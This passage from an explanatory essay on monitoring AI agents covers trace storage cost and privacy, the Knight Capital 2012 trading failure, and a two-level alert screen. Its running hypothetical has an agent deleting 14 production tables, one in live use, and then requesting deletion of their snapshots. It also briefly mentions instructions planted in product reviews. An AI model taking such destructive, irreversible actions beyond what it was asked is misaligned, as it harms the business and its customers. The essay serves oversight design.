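Even perfect attribution on Who&When would identify only an agent and a step, and the engineer needs to know more than that. For the shop, the step might be the one where the agent chose tables by name without checking whether anyone used them. But that mistake did harm only because the agent's key allowed it to delete production tables. The key had that permission before the run began, so no step in the trajectory contains this fault. The trace therefore needs to include permissions and versions as well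 as the agent's actions.

### Privacy and cost

Storing detailed traces costs much less than reading them. The software traces in TRAIL average about 617,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At four characters per token, that is roughly 2.5 megabytes. Suppose a platform has 10,000 such runs a day and keeps them for 90 days:

| Task | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store 90 days of traces (2.2 terabytes) | 2 cents per gigabyte a month | about $45 a month |
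| Have a model read every new trace once | $1 per million tokens | about $6,200 a day |

People review traces even more slowly. Annotating and verifying one for TRAIL took about two hours. A platform can therefore store nearly everything, as long as it reviews only a selection.

Privacy is a stronger reason to store less. A full trace from the shop would contain customers' names and addresses, and copying them into a log creates another place they can leak from. Removing the names isn't enough. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. They also report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, so outside investigators might not be able to see the logs.

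The shop could store a fingerprint and a row count for each table instead of its contents. That would be enough to verify a restored copy, but finding an instruction hidden in a product review requires the text itself.

As a compromise, the shop could delete full texts after 30 days unless someone has reported a problem, but keep the calls, identities and times for a year. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, so the full text would have been deleted by then, but the record of calls could still have shown which run submitted the form. The shop can also store identities separately, as Snowflake does, and record who opens a trace.

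The shop can reasonably keep fewer records for an agent that can only read public pages, but if an agent can delete production data, the shop would struggle to justify a trace that doesn't show why a deletion happened.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Records help little during an incident if nobody sees or understands them in time. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The people responding faced much the same problem as an AI agent's operator, although the faulty program did not use a language model.

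The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US market regulator, explains what went wrong at Knight. Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting meant for the new code switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when a customer's order was filled.

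Starting at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A separate alarm for each email could have caused alarm fatigue, but software could have combined them into a single alert with a count.

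After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 45 minutes. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit. The screen also sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

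Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused Power Peg to run on those servers as well. A display of each server's code version and the number of orders entering and leaving it would have pointed staff to the eighth server. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the router's incoming and outgoing orders.

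Knight's technical staff could have stopped the losses from growing by disconnecting the router, without first finding the cause. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a few minutes' delay was expensive. But Knight had given the staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In announcing a $12 million settlement, the SEC (2013) faulted Knight for not adequately considering the root causes of earlier incidents. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

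### An alert on two levels

The shop's engineer needs enough information to act and a way to check it. One screen can first show what the engineer needs to decide what to do immediately, and a second can link each statement on the first to the trace.

Suppose the agent deletes `checkout_test` at 14:03:05. At 14:03:31, with all 14 tables gone, it requests the deletion of their snapshots. The platform holds that call, pauses the agent and displays the following:

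| Field | First screen | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Clear out the old test tables." The agent assumed that "test" in a table's name meant it was disposable. | Evidence: small experiments |
| Action | The agent deleted 14 tables. A customer order had reached one of them, `checkout_test`, 61 seconds before its deletion. | Evidence: small experiments and Knight |
| Limit crossed | Nobody may delete a production table without approval for that table. The platform found no approval. | Evidence: Knight |
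| Certainty | Confirmed: customers were using the table. Unknown: whether you meant to include it. | Design judgement |
| Stopped | The agent is paused, and its request to delete the snapshots is on hold. | Evidence: incident reports |
| Still running | The checkout page is open and failing. The platform hasn't checked other servers for scripts. | Evidence: incident reports |
| Recovery | You can restore the table as of 12:00. That snapshot expires at 18:00 and lacks 23 later orders. | Design judgement |
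| Choices | Keep the agent paused (default), restore a copy of the table, resume without permission to delete, or end the run. | Design judgement |

"Evidence" here means support for showing that kind of information, not for this wording or layout. Some of that support is weak. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, people found errors by reading the agent's assumptions, but only a few dozen people took part. Staff at Knight, a single company, had trouble with a screen that omitted limits and an account that hid where trades came from, but nobody tested whether a better screen would have led them to disconnect sooner. The incident reports give good reason to list what is still running, since agents' scripts and credentials can outlast the agents, but they don't show that such a list improves operators' decisions.

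The certainty field contains two plain statements because a single figure, such as 87%, would mix two different questions. Database records can confirm that customers were using the table, but only the engineer knows whether she meant to delete it anyway. Two statements seem clearer than one figure, but people often use information about certainty badly, and this format may not solve that.

The recovery deadline affects how quickly she has to decide. The platform could also postpone the snapshot's expiry automatically, since storing it for another day costs almost nothing. It should then update the deadline on the screen, or she may rush a restoration that could have waited.

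Each choice needs a short description of its consequences. Ending the run, for instance, discards the state the agent could resume from. The restoration option creates a separate copy so that a mistaken repair can't overwrite anything. If Knight's staff had tried their repair on one disconnected server before applying it to seven, they might have discovered that it activated Power Peg.

If the engineer doesn't respond, the agent stays paused. This protects the snapshots, but the checkout keeps failing, so the platform should call someone else after a few minutes.

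When she selects a statement, the second screen opens the records behind it:

| Statement | Record in the trace | What the record can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assumed that the table was disposable | Its written explanation, and its calls, none of which checked for recent orders | Why it made the assumption |
| Customers were using the table | The database's entry for an order at 14:02:04 | Whether that order was a test by staff |
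| The platform found no approval | A search of the approval system for the call's identifier | Whether somebody approved the deletion in conversation |
| The agent is paused | The pause command, and the absence of later calls in the database log | Whether a script is running elsewhere |
| The table is recoverable | The snapshot's identifier and the result of its last test restoration | Whether the snapshot has been damaged since that test |

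Linking statements to records is a design judgement, but the experiments with explanations suggest that the links should lead to independent records wherever possible. A link from the agent's summary to its own explanation would only repeat the agent's claim. Where no independent record exists, the screen should mark the statement as the agent's claim. If a record is missing, the screen should show that it is missing instead of leaving the statement out.

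After restoring the table, the engineer can use the same screen to look for the root cause. From the deletion call, she opens the identity record and finds that the agent used a key left over from last year's database move that still lets it delete any table. The version record shows no recent change to the model or the software, and the table descriptions contain no planted text. She cancels the old key and issues one that works only on tables on an approved list. She then replays the request in a copy of the database to confirm that the new key doesn't let the agent delete `checkout_test`, even if it tries.
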